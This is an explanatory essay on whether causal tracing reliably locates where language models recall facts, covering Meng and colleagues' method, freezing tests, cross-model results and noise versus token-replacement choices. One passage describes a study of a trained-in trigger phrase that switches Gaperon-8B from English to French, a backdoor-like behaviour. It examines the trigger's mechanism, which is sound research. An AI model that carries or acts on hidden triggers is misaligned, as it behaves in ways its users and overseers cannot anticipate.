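# Whether causal tracing reliably finds what causes a neural network to recall a fact

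## What would it mean to find the cause of a fact inside a network?

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding which internal states of a language model matter when it recalls a fact. The method damages the name in a prompt, puts back one internal state at a time, and records how far the right answer returns. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, many of the states that restored the answer were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that factual associations occupy a particular part of the network. How strong that evidence is depends on what it means for a fact to be located there, since good evidence for one meaning is often weak evidence for the others.

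### How a transformer gets from a prompt to an answer

GPT-2 XL is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. This starting vector is the token's embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At every token position the model keeps a running sum, the residual stream, and each layer adds two things to it:

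h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the residual stream at token i after layer l, a(i, l) is the output of that layer's attention, and m(i, l) is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the larger one).

In GPT-style models, each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. A head scores the current position and earlier ones for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds a weighted mixture of transformed vectors from those positions to the current position's state. The state at "Needle" can therefore draw on "The" and "Space" but not on "is in downtown", so it is the same whether the prompt goes on to ask for the city, the height or the architect. Many of the states that causal tracing picks out are at this position. If they hold "Seattle", they hold it without any information about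 which of these facts the prompt asks for.

The MLP layer works on one position at a time. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its output as a sum over neurons:

MLP(x) = g(x · k₁) v₁ + g(x · k₂) v₂ + …

Each neuron multiplies the incoming vector x by its own input vector k, passes the result through a nonlinear function g, and adds its output vector v in proportion. In 2021, Geva and colleagues interpreted this as a memory with keys and values. On that reading, some neurons in a middle layer have keys that match the state at "Needle" and values that push the model towards "Seattle". But the formula holds whatever the neurons encode, so we can't tell from it whether they store facts.

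After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream at the final token and multiplies it by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Since the residual stream is a sum, the logit for "Seattle" splits into separate contributions from the attention heads and MLP layers, if one treats the normalisation as fixed. These contributions include only what each component adds at the final position, so the largest one may not show where the fact comes from. The MLP layers at "Needle" are left out because they can affect the answer only through attention heads that carry information to later tokens. To measure that effect, one has to change the state and run the rest of the network again.

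After training, the weights, such as the vectors k and v, are the same for every prompt. The states, also called activations, exist only while the model processes a particular prompt. Causal tracing works on states, but people usually want to know about weights.

### What counts as one fact

Meng and colleagues represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). To test a model for it, they write a prompt that expresses the subject and relation, then check whether the model supplies the object. The triple doesn't specify the prompt's wording. One could also ask "In which city is the Space Needle?" or offer four cities to choose from. One could ask whether "The Space Needle is in Seattle" is true, which the model can answer correctly without producing the word "Seattle". Or one could ask for the mayor of the city where the Space Needle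 stands, which makes the fact an intermediate step.

On the web page that accompanies the paper, Meng and colleagues distinguish knowing a fact from saying it. In their view, a model that knows a fact can apply it across different wordings and contexts. For example, a model that has learned the false claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should also tell someone visiting the tower to travel to Rome. By that standard, a result on one sentence is only initial evidence about what a model knows.

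### Three claims behind one phrase

Suppose a researcher reports that the Seattle fact is located in a middle layer, at the last token of "Space Needle". That could be any of these claims:

| Claim | What it says | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Information | During this run, this state carries information about the answer | For mere presence, a reliable way to read the answer from the state; for use, a change to the state that changes the answer |
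| Storage | These weights hold the association between the Space Needle and Seattle | A change to the weights that alters this fact and spares others, plus reason to think the change altered the stored fact and did not just override it |
| Common causal factor | Every expression of the fact depends on this state or these weights | The same intervention has the same effect across paraphrases, multiple choice, true-or-false questions and multi-step questions |

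Causal tracing bears directly on the information claim, but it doesn't establish storage. In an extreme case, if we damage the embeddings of "Space Needle" and then restore all of them, the answer returns in full because no damage remains. Yet the embeddings may only identify the building, with the link to Seattle added at a later layer. Similarly, restoring a state in a middle layer could just give later weights an undamaged representation of the building, and those weights could then supply the city.

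There is some evidence for states of roughly this kind. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes single neurons tied to a named entity. Suppressing them impairs the model's recall of facts about that entity, and activating just one is often enough to steer the model towards such facts. The paper treats these neurons as access points, which fits the results better than calling them stores, because one neuron affects many different facts about its entity. The effect was clearest in Qwen2.5-7B, and weaker and less consistent in the other models.

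A network can also store a fact without recalling it when asked. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes models trained on one new fact after another until they stopped answering questions about some of the earlier ones. Training on repeated statements of a fact had raised the log-probability of a standard sentence stating it, and about 69% of that rise remained for the forgotten facts. Asked about these facts, the models often gave the newest fact instead. A test that checks only whether the answer appears can therefore miss information that remains in the weights.

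The common-factor claim asks for more again, and it may be false of many facts however well one measures. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, compare language models with databases, where every query about a fact draws on a single source of truth. For each pair of a fact and a task (a question format, roughly) they searched for a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons that met three conditions:

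- Necessity: setting the components' outputs to zero ruins the answer.
- Sufficiency: copying their activations from a normal run into one where placeholder tokens replace the subject brings the answer back.
- Specificity: neither intervention affects the same fact in other tasks, or other facts in the same task.

Elhelo and colleagues found such sets in four models. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, zeroing the components for one task cut accuracy on that task by 29% to 89%, but cut accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, or on other facts, by no more than 8%. This is strong evidence that each task depends on some components of its own, but weaker evidence that the tasks share none, because the search favored components specific to one task and would have passed over any that all the tasks use. They did find partial overlap for some tasks, especially those where the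 model picks among given answers. Still, a researcher who traced only sentence completions could find a real cause of those completions and learn little about what causes the multiple-choice answers.

### Reading a state and changing it

Before causal tracing, researchers usually studied what a network's internal states contain by training a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property from those states. If a probe can predict "Seattle" from the state at "Needle", the state carries information about the city. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that the probe and the model are trained separately, so the probe's success doesn't show whether the model uses the same information.

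*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that takes three numbers, i, j and k, and computes three internal values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. Its output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the middle value affects the output. For inputs 2, 3 and 4, the internal values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first value can read i + j perfectly, but replacing that 5 with 100 leaves the output at 9. Someone with only the probe might well conclude, wrongly, that the network adds i and j first and then adds k.

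The same gap appears in trained networks. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which every training example had the same value for some linguistic property, making the property useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict it. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that a probe could accurately read the count from some final-layer states, even though swapping those states between runs no longer changed the model's answer. In a language model judging factual statements, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that the features a probe weighted most overlapped only weakly with those the model's output was sensitive to. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the output flipped the output substantially more than switching off the same number that mattered only to the probe.

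An intervention avoids this particular mistake by changing a state, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the state affects the answer in that setting. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accordingly recommends using probes to generate hypotheses, and interventions or other methods to confirm them. Causal tracing intervenes in this way, which is the main reason to take it more seriously than a probe's accuracy score.

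Intervening on a state doesn't necessarily reveal what the state does. In the image-model experiments, swapping some middle-layer states also flipped the count, although probes recovered little about the count from them. The swaps showed that these states mattered, but not whether they carried the count or some intermediate signal that later layers needed. Similarly, if removing a state leaves the answer intact, the model may not use that state, or another pathway may have supplied the same information.

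### Why the distinction matters

Much practical work starts from a claim about which part of a network is responsible for a behaviour. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) organise their survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, around finding the responsible component and then intervening on it to improve the model. Someone who wants to correct an outdated fact hopes to change a few weights and have the correction hold however the question is worded. If those weights are used for only one question format, the model may still give the old answer in others. Removing dangerous knowledge, such as instructions for making explosives, is harder because a determined user needs only one remaining way to get it. Tests of what a model knows have the same problem, since a model that fails a multiple-choice test on a topic may still be able to write out the answer.

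Researchers have not settled how far localisation can support work like this. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that even when changing one component greatly alters the answer, most of the mechanism may lie elsewhere, because transformers can represent the same information in many places at once. In one of their examples, causal tracing identifies an MLP layer that retrieves facts about Paris. That pathway may be real, but there may be others that the analysis missed. They add that the sets of components researchers propose as explanations are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the behaviour. If someone tries to delete a fact by editing only those components, it could survive in the rest of the network.

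## How does causal tracing work, and what has it found?

Causal tracing compares three runs of a model on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", where the right answer is "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual. The researcher saves the state h(i, l) at every token i and layer l, and notes the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. Much of the information about which building the prompt names is now gone, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
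3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the noise again but overwrites one state with its saved clean value when the computation reaches it. The remaining layers then run without further changes.

Repeating the restored run for every token and layer gives a grid of scores, one for each state.

Meng and colleagues drew the noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings, and repeated each trace with ten samples of noise. They found that noise of only one standard deviation affects the answer so little that any repair is hard to measure. Other researchers corrupt the prompt by replacing the name with a similar one, a method called token replacement, and their results can differ.

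Restoring one state does not undo the damage elsewhere. Later layers at the same token start from the clean state, but attention still brings in information from damaged states at the other tokens of the name.

Two differences in probability summarise the result. The total effect (TE) is what the noise costs, and the indirect effect (IE) is what restoring one state wins back:

TE = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

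IE(i, l) = P(restored at i, l) − P(corrupted)

P is the probability of the correct answer in each run. For the Space Needle prompt, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring part of the network brought the probability back to 0.6, the indirect effect there would be 0.599, or 65% of the loss. The paper's chart of this trace has a row for each token and a column for each layer, and the shade of each cell shows the probability of "Seattle" after a window of ten neighbouring MLP outputs is restored.

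### Where the formulas come from

The term "indirect effect" belongs to mediation analysis, a part of causal statistics. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first presented in 2001, discusses a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The drug's total effect therefore mixes what it does directly with what it does by way of aspirin. To isolate the aspirin route, Pearl imagines withholding the drug while giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug:

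NIE = E[Y(x*, Z(x))] − E[Y(x*)]

NIE stands for natural indirect effect. Y is recovery, x is treatment, x* is no treatment, Z(x) is the amount of aspirin a treated patient takes, and E is the average over patients. Causal tracing has the same form, with the clean name as the treatment, the corrupted name as no treatment, and the internal state as the amount of aspirin. In the restored run, the network receives the corrupted name along with the internal state that the clean name would have produced.

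This comparison is usually impossible with patients, because the same person would have to be both treated and untreated. But researchers can run a network on the same prompt as often as they like. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) describe this as a major advantage over drug studies. Tracing can measure an indirect effect without the extra assumptions a medical study would need to estimate it.

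Pearl also proves that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but not in general. Suppose a drug works only when taken with aspirin, aspirin alone does nothing, and patients take aspirin only when given the drug. The drug then cures them, but its direct effect (without aspirin) and its indirect effect (through aspirin alone) are both zero. Neural networks are nonlinear, so the indirect effects of different states need not add up to the total effect.

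Vig and colleagues applied this analysis to gender bias in language models, mainly versions of GPT-2. In one example, given the prompt "The nurse said that", the model assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To find the indirect effect of a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, gave the neuron the value it has for "man", and measured how much the ratio changed. Meng and colleagues used the same logic, but they damaged the name with noise instead of swapping a word, and they inserted clean states into a damaged run instead of altered states into a normal one.

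In the gender experiments, most of the neurons with the largest effects were in the embeddings and the first layer. This is expected when two prompts differ in a single word, because that word's embedding contains the whole difference between them. In causal tracing, many subjects are several tokens long, so restoring the embedding of one token leaves the others damaged. A peak in the middle layers may therefore partly reflect where the model has combined the tokens of a name. This is one reason to be careful about interpreting the peak as the place where a fact is stored.

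### What tracing found in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues took their facts from CounterFact, a dataset they built to test model editing. Each record pairs a true fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, with a false answer to replace the true one. It also has prompts that reword the fact, and prompts about similar subjects, such as the Louvre, that share the same true answer. This second set is used to check whether an edit wrongly changes other facts.

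They had GPT-2 XL continue prompts made from these facts, choosing the most probable token at each step. They kept the texts in which the model named the correct object before any other capitalised word, and cut each one off just before the object. They then used a random 1,000 of these shortened texts as the prompts for tracing. The results therefore describe facts the model can already produce by completing a sentence. Even so, the correct token had an average probability of only 27.0%, so the typical trace is much less clear-cut than the one for the Space Needle.

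| What is restored | Where | Average probability of the correct answer | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run, no damage | – | 27.0% | – |
| Nothing | – | 8.47% | 0% |
| One state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 17.2% (15.0% in the appendix) | 47% (35%) |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 15.0% | 35% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | 10.1% | 9% |
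| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | 16.5% | 43% |

The model has 48 layers, numbered from 0. The paper's main text reports a peak average indirect effect of 8.7 percentage points for a single state, which implies a probability of about 17.2%. But the appendix gives a probability of 15.0% for what appears to be the same peak, a rise of only 6.5 points. Either figure would make this one of the most influential places in the network.

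The strong effects fall into two groups, which Meng and colleagues call the late site and the early site. The late site is in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt, where attention has the larger role. Strong effects are expected there, because restoring the final state at that token restores the answer completely. The early site, which they present as their new discovery, is in the middle layers at the last subject token, well before the model has to answer. At the early site, the MLP outputs matter more than the attention outputs, with an average indirect effect of 6.6 points against 1.6.

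Restoring a state is a much bigger intervention than restoring an MLP output, which is only one layer's contribution to the running sum. Restoring a single MLP output had almost no effect. Meng and colleagues suggest that the decisive information builds up over many layers, so they restored the MLP outputs of ten layers at a time. This locates the effect less precisely, because ten layers are about a fifth of the network. Wider windows can also make effects look larger.

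Restoring the best window of MLP outputs reverses about 35% of the loss. The rest can't simply be assigned to other parts of the network, because the effects of restoring different parts need not add up. Still, 35% is modest for a site that is supposed to hold the fact. It is better evidence that these layers take part in recall than that they account for most of it.

### Freezing the MLP outputs

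The table doesn't show whether a restored state already contains the answer or only provides an undamaged representation of the subject that later layers use to compute it, so Meng and colleagues ran a further test.

They recorded the MLP outputs at the last subject token during the corrupted run. Then they restored a clean state at that token, as in ordinary tracing, but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values so that the MLP layers could not respond to the clean state. They compared the indirect effect with and without this freezing to measure how much of it depended on the MLP layers. In Pearl's terms, the effect measured with the outputs frozen is a path-specific effect, because it includes only paths that avoid the MLP outputs at that token.

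Freezing the MLP outputs removed the effect of restoring clean states at the lowest layers but made little difference at higher ones. A clean state at a low layer seems to help only because later MLP layers process it, whereas a state at a higher layer already carries the result. Freezing the attention outputs in the same way produced no such difference between low and higher layers.

This is stronger evidence that the MLP layers play a role than the restoration scores alone, because it separates what a state contains from what later layers do with it. But it doesn't show what the MLP layers compute. They might add "Seattle", add many facts about the building at once, or refine the representation of the name so that a later part of the network can use it. The frozen layers also still add outputs based on the damaged name, and some of the lost effect could come from those outputs interfering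 with the clean state.

Meng and colleagues proposed, more specifically, that factual recall happens in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token. Under their hypothesis, each of these layers takes in a representation of the subject and outputs properties the model has memorised about it. The outputs accumulate at that token, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt.

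"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" conjectures that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, rather than each fact having its own layer. The paper tests this by changing the weights of a single layer with its editing method, ROME.

### Facts that do not fit the average

Some prompts are clear exceptions to the average pattern, including several that Meng and colleagues show themselves. When the model recalls the developer of "Windows Media Player", the decisive word is "Windows" rather than the last words of the name. A very similar prompt about NTFS, a Microsoft file system, follows the usual pattern, with a strong effect at the last letter. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric in Tokyo, the decisive word is "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric", and for where Madame de Montesson died, it is "Madame".

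In each of these exceptions, part of the name is a good clue to the answer. "Windows" suggests Microsoft whatever the product, and "Madame" suggests France without identifying the woman. The model may be using a general association instead of recalling a fact about the particular subject. In another example, no part of the subject's name is decisive, and the model seems to rely on the word "performing" in the prompt to guess that a musician plays the piano. Causal tracing only measures the probability of the correct answer, so it does not distinguish a lucky guess from a recalled fact.

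The depth of the peak also varies. When Meng and colleagues chose the best window of MLP outputs separately for each prompt, the average probability rose to 23.6%, compared with 15.0% for the best fixed window. Some of this increase is automatic, because the largest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. But we would also expect an increase if different facts depended on different layers.

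Hase and colleagues examined how results vary between facts by tracing 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, restoring five MLP outputs at a time. For many facts, the effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where researchers usually edit this model. Some peaks were at layers 1 to 3 and others at layers 16 to 20. An average peak in the lower-middle layers therefore doesn't show that a particular fact depends on those layers.

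### Larger models of the same kind

Meng and colleagues repeated their traces in GPT-J and in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. They used the same prompts, except those that the larger model would answer differently, and adjusted the noise to suit each model's embeddings. Both models had an early site at the last subject token, with a large contribution from the MLP layers. Two smaller versions of GPT-2, with 334 million and 774 million parameters, did as well, although the peak layer varied between models.

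The one notable difference was that restoring attention outputs in the first few layers at the last subject token had a much clearer effect in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues offered two explanations. Attention might play a larger part in storing facts in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, or these models might have to gather the tokens of a name within a layer or two because they have fewer layers (28 and 44, against 48 in GPT-2 XL).

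A follow-up, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), used the freezing test to try to decide between these. It traced 501 facts in GPT-J, with ten noise samples for each. Freezing the MLP outputs greatly reduced the effect of restoring early states but made less difference after layer 8, so the paper identified layers 3 to 8 as the critical range. Freezing the attention outputs hardly changed the effect of restoring states. The paper concluded that early attention probably recognises the name and is not an important part of recalling facts about it.

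### Attention or MLP layers?

Causal tracing has given different results in some other model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. For each model they used 100 CounterFact sentences that it completed correctly. The GPT and LLaMA models mostly had their largest effects in early MLP layers at the last subject token. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect. Choe and colleagues found that attention was more important than the MLP layers in the 1.5-billion-parameter versions of these models.

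The freezing test gave a different picture. For four models, Choe and colleagues found the layer where the effect was most concentrated, froze its attention or MLP output, and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared:

| Model | Effect lost when attention is frozen | Effect lost when the MLP is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
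| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, MLP layers matter more than attention in every model, and attention matters least in the two models where restoring it had seemed important. Choe and colleagues argue that freezing doesn't properly suppress attention, because information can bypass a frozen layer.

These scores may have another explanation, because the freezing test leaves only the state at the last subject token clean. If the name has several tokens, the earlier ones remain corrupted. Attention at the last token then draws damaged information from them, so freezing its output changes little. Restoring attention outputs, by contrast, brings in clean information from the rest of the name. A model that used early attention to put the name together and MLP layers to process the result would therefore produce this combination of scores. The same argument weakens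 the earlier conclusion about GPT-J, since we would expect freezing attention to have a small effect for long names even if attention mattered a great deal.

Assembling the name probably doesn't fully explain why the Qwen-based models rely more on early attention than the GPT models do. The difference remained when Choe and colleagues tested another set of 100 sentences whose subjects are a single token, which leaves no name to assemble. In all four models tested, the effect at the token right after the subject also grew, which suggests that some of the processing moves there when the subject is short.

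As a further check, Choe and colleagues set attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers. They then counted how many of the model's 50 most probable next tokens resembled words that Wikipedia uses in connection with the subject. Zeroing early attention outputs substantially lowered this count in most Qwen models. But it also lowered it substantially in LLaMA-3.2-3B, which had looked like an MLP-based model in the restoration test, and the results for one DeepSeek model were inconsistent. The count also doesn't directly measure recall of a particular fact, because a model could still produce words related to the Space Needle without being able to name its city.

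Choe and colleagues could not explain why the families differ. MLP width, number of attention heads, attention type and vocabulary size did not account for the pattern. An early site at the last subject token does appear consistently across their models. The claim that MLP layers contribute most of the effect there has much weaker support outside the GPT and LLaMA families.

### Models that fill in blanks

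All the models so far process text from left to right, so the last subject token is the first position that has access to the whole name. Masked diffusion models instead learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, and every position can draw on every other. They generate text by starting from a row of blanks and filling them in over several steps. If the early site were just a by-product of left-to-right processing, one might expect it to disappear in these models.

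Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two diffusion models with similar left-to-right models, pairing LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. They started with 1,209 facts that Meng and colleagues had collected for tracing and, for each model, kept those it answered correctly. For the diffusion models, they added eight blanks after the prompt and measured the answer's probability at the first one. Otherwise, they followed the standard procedure, adding noise to the subject and restoring MLP and attention outputs in windows of ten layers.

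All four models had an early site at the last subject token, in the early to middle layers, where MLP outputs contributed most. In Qwen2.5 and Dream, early attention also had an effect, though a smaller one. This partly supports Choe and colleagues, who also found an attention effect in Qwen models but gave it more weight.

The diffusion models had weaker peaks. Among the third of facts that each model answered most confidently, restoration at the peak recovered on average 86% of the loss in LLaMA-3 and 77% in Qwen2.5, but 31% in the diffusion model LLaDA and 53% in Dream, the other diffusion model. Differences in the models' confidence could have caused this gap, so Park and Jo also compared facts with similar clean probabilities. Restoration still recovered less in the diffusion model in every comparison. They conclude that recall in the diffusion models is more spread out over layers and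 positions.

LLaDA is more informative than Dream because its developers trained it from scratch. Dream's developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5, so Dream could have inherited the early site. Since LLaDA has the site too, left-to-right training can't be the only thing that produces it. LLaDA's low peak also means that researchers can find the usual location in a model while missing much of what contributes to its answers.

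Park and Jo checked the location with two other methods. In one, they multiplied each MLP output by the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which estimates how much that output contributes. In the other, they set the MLP outputs in ten neighbouring layers to zero and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. Both methods ranked the layers much as tracing did, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. The agreement with zeroing is particularly useful because zeroing removes something from an undamaged run, whereas tracing repairs a damaged one. Gradient methods do not always agree with tracing, however, as Meng and colleagues had tried integrated gradients on GPT-2 XL and got scattered maps with no visible early site.

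Five of the six models in three further pairs had their strongest effect at the last subject token. The exception was DiffuGPT-m, a small diffusion model adapted from GPT-2, which peaked at the first subject token. There is no obvious reason why the last token should always be the important one in a model where every position can attend to the whole name.

### Models with many experts

Many large models replace each MLP layer with a set of smaller networks called experts. For every token, a router selects a few experts and combines their outputs. If restoring the combined output recovers an answer, that doesn't show whether a single expert was responsible.

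Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, traced factual recall in two models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of the 128 experts in each layer for each token, and Mixtral-8x7B, which uses two of eight. For each model, they went through CounterFact's 21,919 records in random order until they had 256 suitable facts. They used half of these facts to choose a layer and an expert, and the other half to test the choice, which guards against crediting a component that did well by chance.

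They also measured the logit difference, which is the raw score of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, instead of the answer's probability. They added noise to the subject as usual, restored the combined output of one layer's experts, and recorded how much the logit difference rose. Then they restored the contribution of one expert at a time, keeping the router's choices fixed.

In Qwen3, restoring layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90 on the test facts. One expert, number 69, accounted for about half of this increase (0.46) and had a much larger effect than other active experts in the same layer. Its effect was specific to the fact, since inserting the expert's output from a different fact had almost no effect (−0.03). But restoring this expert never made the correct answer the model's most probable next token in the test cases.

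Mixtral gave the opposite result. Restoring layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.46, but the expert chosen for testing contributed only 0.10, less than other active experts. Only the pair of experts that the router had selected stood out, with an effect 0.30 larger than that of randomly chosen pairs. A search for a single responsible expert would have failed, even though restoring the whole layer worked.

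The two models differ in too many ways to say why. Lu and colleagues also restored outputs only at the last token of the prompt, so their results concern the late site, where the model is about to answer. The experts' contributions might be distributed quite differently at the last subject token.

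## How much does the answer depend on how the tracing is done?

Meng and colleagues damaged each name with random noise, restored MLP outputs ten layers at a time, and scored the result by the probability of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied these choices one at a time. In the same model, the early site stood out clearly under some settings but barely appeared under others.

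### Random noise or another name

Token replacement needs pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens and different answers. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs from the facts that Meng and colleagues had collected. One pair is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" (Paris) and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of" (Kyoto). To trace the Paris fact, they ran GPT-2 XL on the Kinkakuji prompt, inserted states saved from the Eiffel Tower prompt, and measured how far the answer moved towards Paris. They then traced the same prompts with noise. The model gave the right answer an average probability of 49.0% on these prompts, against 27.0% in the original sample, so it recalls these facts relatively well.

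Restoring five MLP outputs at the last subject token produced a clear peak near layer 16 with noise, but that peak nearly vanished with token replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement, and the gap appeared with both probability and logit difference as the metric.

One possible reason is that noise and replacement remove different information. Noise removes most of the information about the subject, including that it is a famous building. Kinkakuji Temple is also a famous building in a city, so replacing the subject with it leaves that information in place. If the middle MLP layers mainly compute what kind of thing the subject is, the peak should be high under noise and low under replacement. This explanation, if correct, would weaken the claim that these layers supply the city.

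But replacing the subject also introduces a competing answer, "Kyoto". When five layers receive their Eiffel Tower values, the other layers at that token still process Kinkakuji and may keep adding "Kyoto". A low peak could then mean only that five layers are too few to outweigh the rest. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever suitable pairs exist. They warn that noise could conceivably give illusory results, but they do not claim that the noise results on facts are illusory or overly inflated. They also report an opposite case, in which they traced simple arithmetic in GPT-J by damaging the two numbers in each problem and restoring one MLP layer at the last token of the prompt. Replacement gave the sharper peak for addition and subtraction, by a factor of up to four, while the two methods nearly matched for multiplication.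 So no fixed correction would turn a noise result into a replacement result.

### Does noise break the model?

The main worry about noise is that it puts the model into states that never occur in ordinary use. Zhang and Nanda looked for this problem in GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already identified many of the attention heads that do this task. Three of them, called name movers, copy whichever name they attend to into the answer.

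On undamaged prompts, the name movers gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the heads switched to "John" but otherwise behaved as before. When noise was added to the second "John" instead, the heads gave 0.26 of their attention to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John".

A model that can't tell which name came up twice has no reason to prefer either, so an even split doesn't by itself show a malfunction. Zhang and Nanda found stronger evidence by restoring a group of earlier heads that largely determine what the name movers attend to. This recovered all of the lost logit difference after token replacement (a score of 1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only about half after noise (0.49). Noise had apparently damaged something else that the name movers needed. A component can therefore get a low score under noise even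 when its own contribution is intact, so noise may lead tracing to miss causes as well as exaggerate them. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it comes from a task about names in a sentence, not from recalled facts.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on a newer model, Gaperon-8B, again for a behavior other than recalling facts. The model's developers trained it to switch from English to French after a certain three-word Latin phrase. The researchers damaged the phrase either with noise or by substituting common English words such as "the" and "of". Under noise, the model produced degenerate text, such as repeated characters or fragments of code, in six of ten test cases.

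They then restored the clean residual stream at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the recovery scores for the two kinds of damage differed by at most about three percentage points. At layer 3, the score was 1% with noise and 47% with ordinary words. Kulumba and colleagues explain that heads in layers 4 to 7 still have to get information from the Latin phrase's positions, and noise leaves nothing usable there. They conclude that their overall account of the mechanism holds under both methods. That seems fair for the later layers, but the 47% at layer 3 fits poorly with their finding that the signal builds up mainly around layers 4 and 5.

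### Other kinds of noise

Meng and colleagues tested whether their results held with other kinds of noise. They tried noise from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real token embeddings, and noise from a uniform distribution spanning three standard deviations either side of zero. Both produced smaller effects than the original noise, but the effects were still large enough to trace.

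These checks make it unlikely that the early site depends on one particular noise formula. But every version still adds random numbers to the name, so the checks don't resolve the objection based on token replacement.

The amount of noise matters too. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied the noise amplitude from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 Small and found that the set of components identified as important changed. The paper argues that changing the amplitude changes the experimental question. Lu and colleagues varied the noise in Qwen3 while keeping their chosen layer and expert fixed, and found that the overall pattern held. The two results are compatible because a component can keep a positive effect at several noise levels without ranking first in a new search at each one.

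Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, removed the name without using noise or a second name. They distinguish damage that deletes information from damage that "spoofs" the later layers by giving them false or incoherent information. Tracing is supposed to measure the effect of deleting information, so they replaced the subject's embeddings with a constant that carries no information about the particular subject, and trained that constant to do as little extra harm as possible.

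They repeated the factual traces on GPT-2 XL, using 60% of the facts to train the constant and the other 40% to compare it with noise. The constant removed more of the answer than noise did, cutting its average probability from 30.6% to 8.7%, against 12.3% for noise. Yet the traces were sharper:

| Attention outputs restored at the last token of the prompt, five layers at a time | Share of the loss recovered, noise | Share of the loss recovered, constant |
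|---|---|---|
| Best window (layers 30 to 34 with the constant) | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Windows centred on layers 15 to 23, average | 7.0% | 1.7% |

The higher peak is partly a product of the method, because Li and Janson chose the constant to minimise the loss that remains after restoration. The low scores in the middle layers are harder to dismiss, since the same training should have raised them too. They suggest that some of the small positive effects in noise traces come from the noise.

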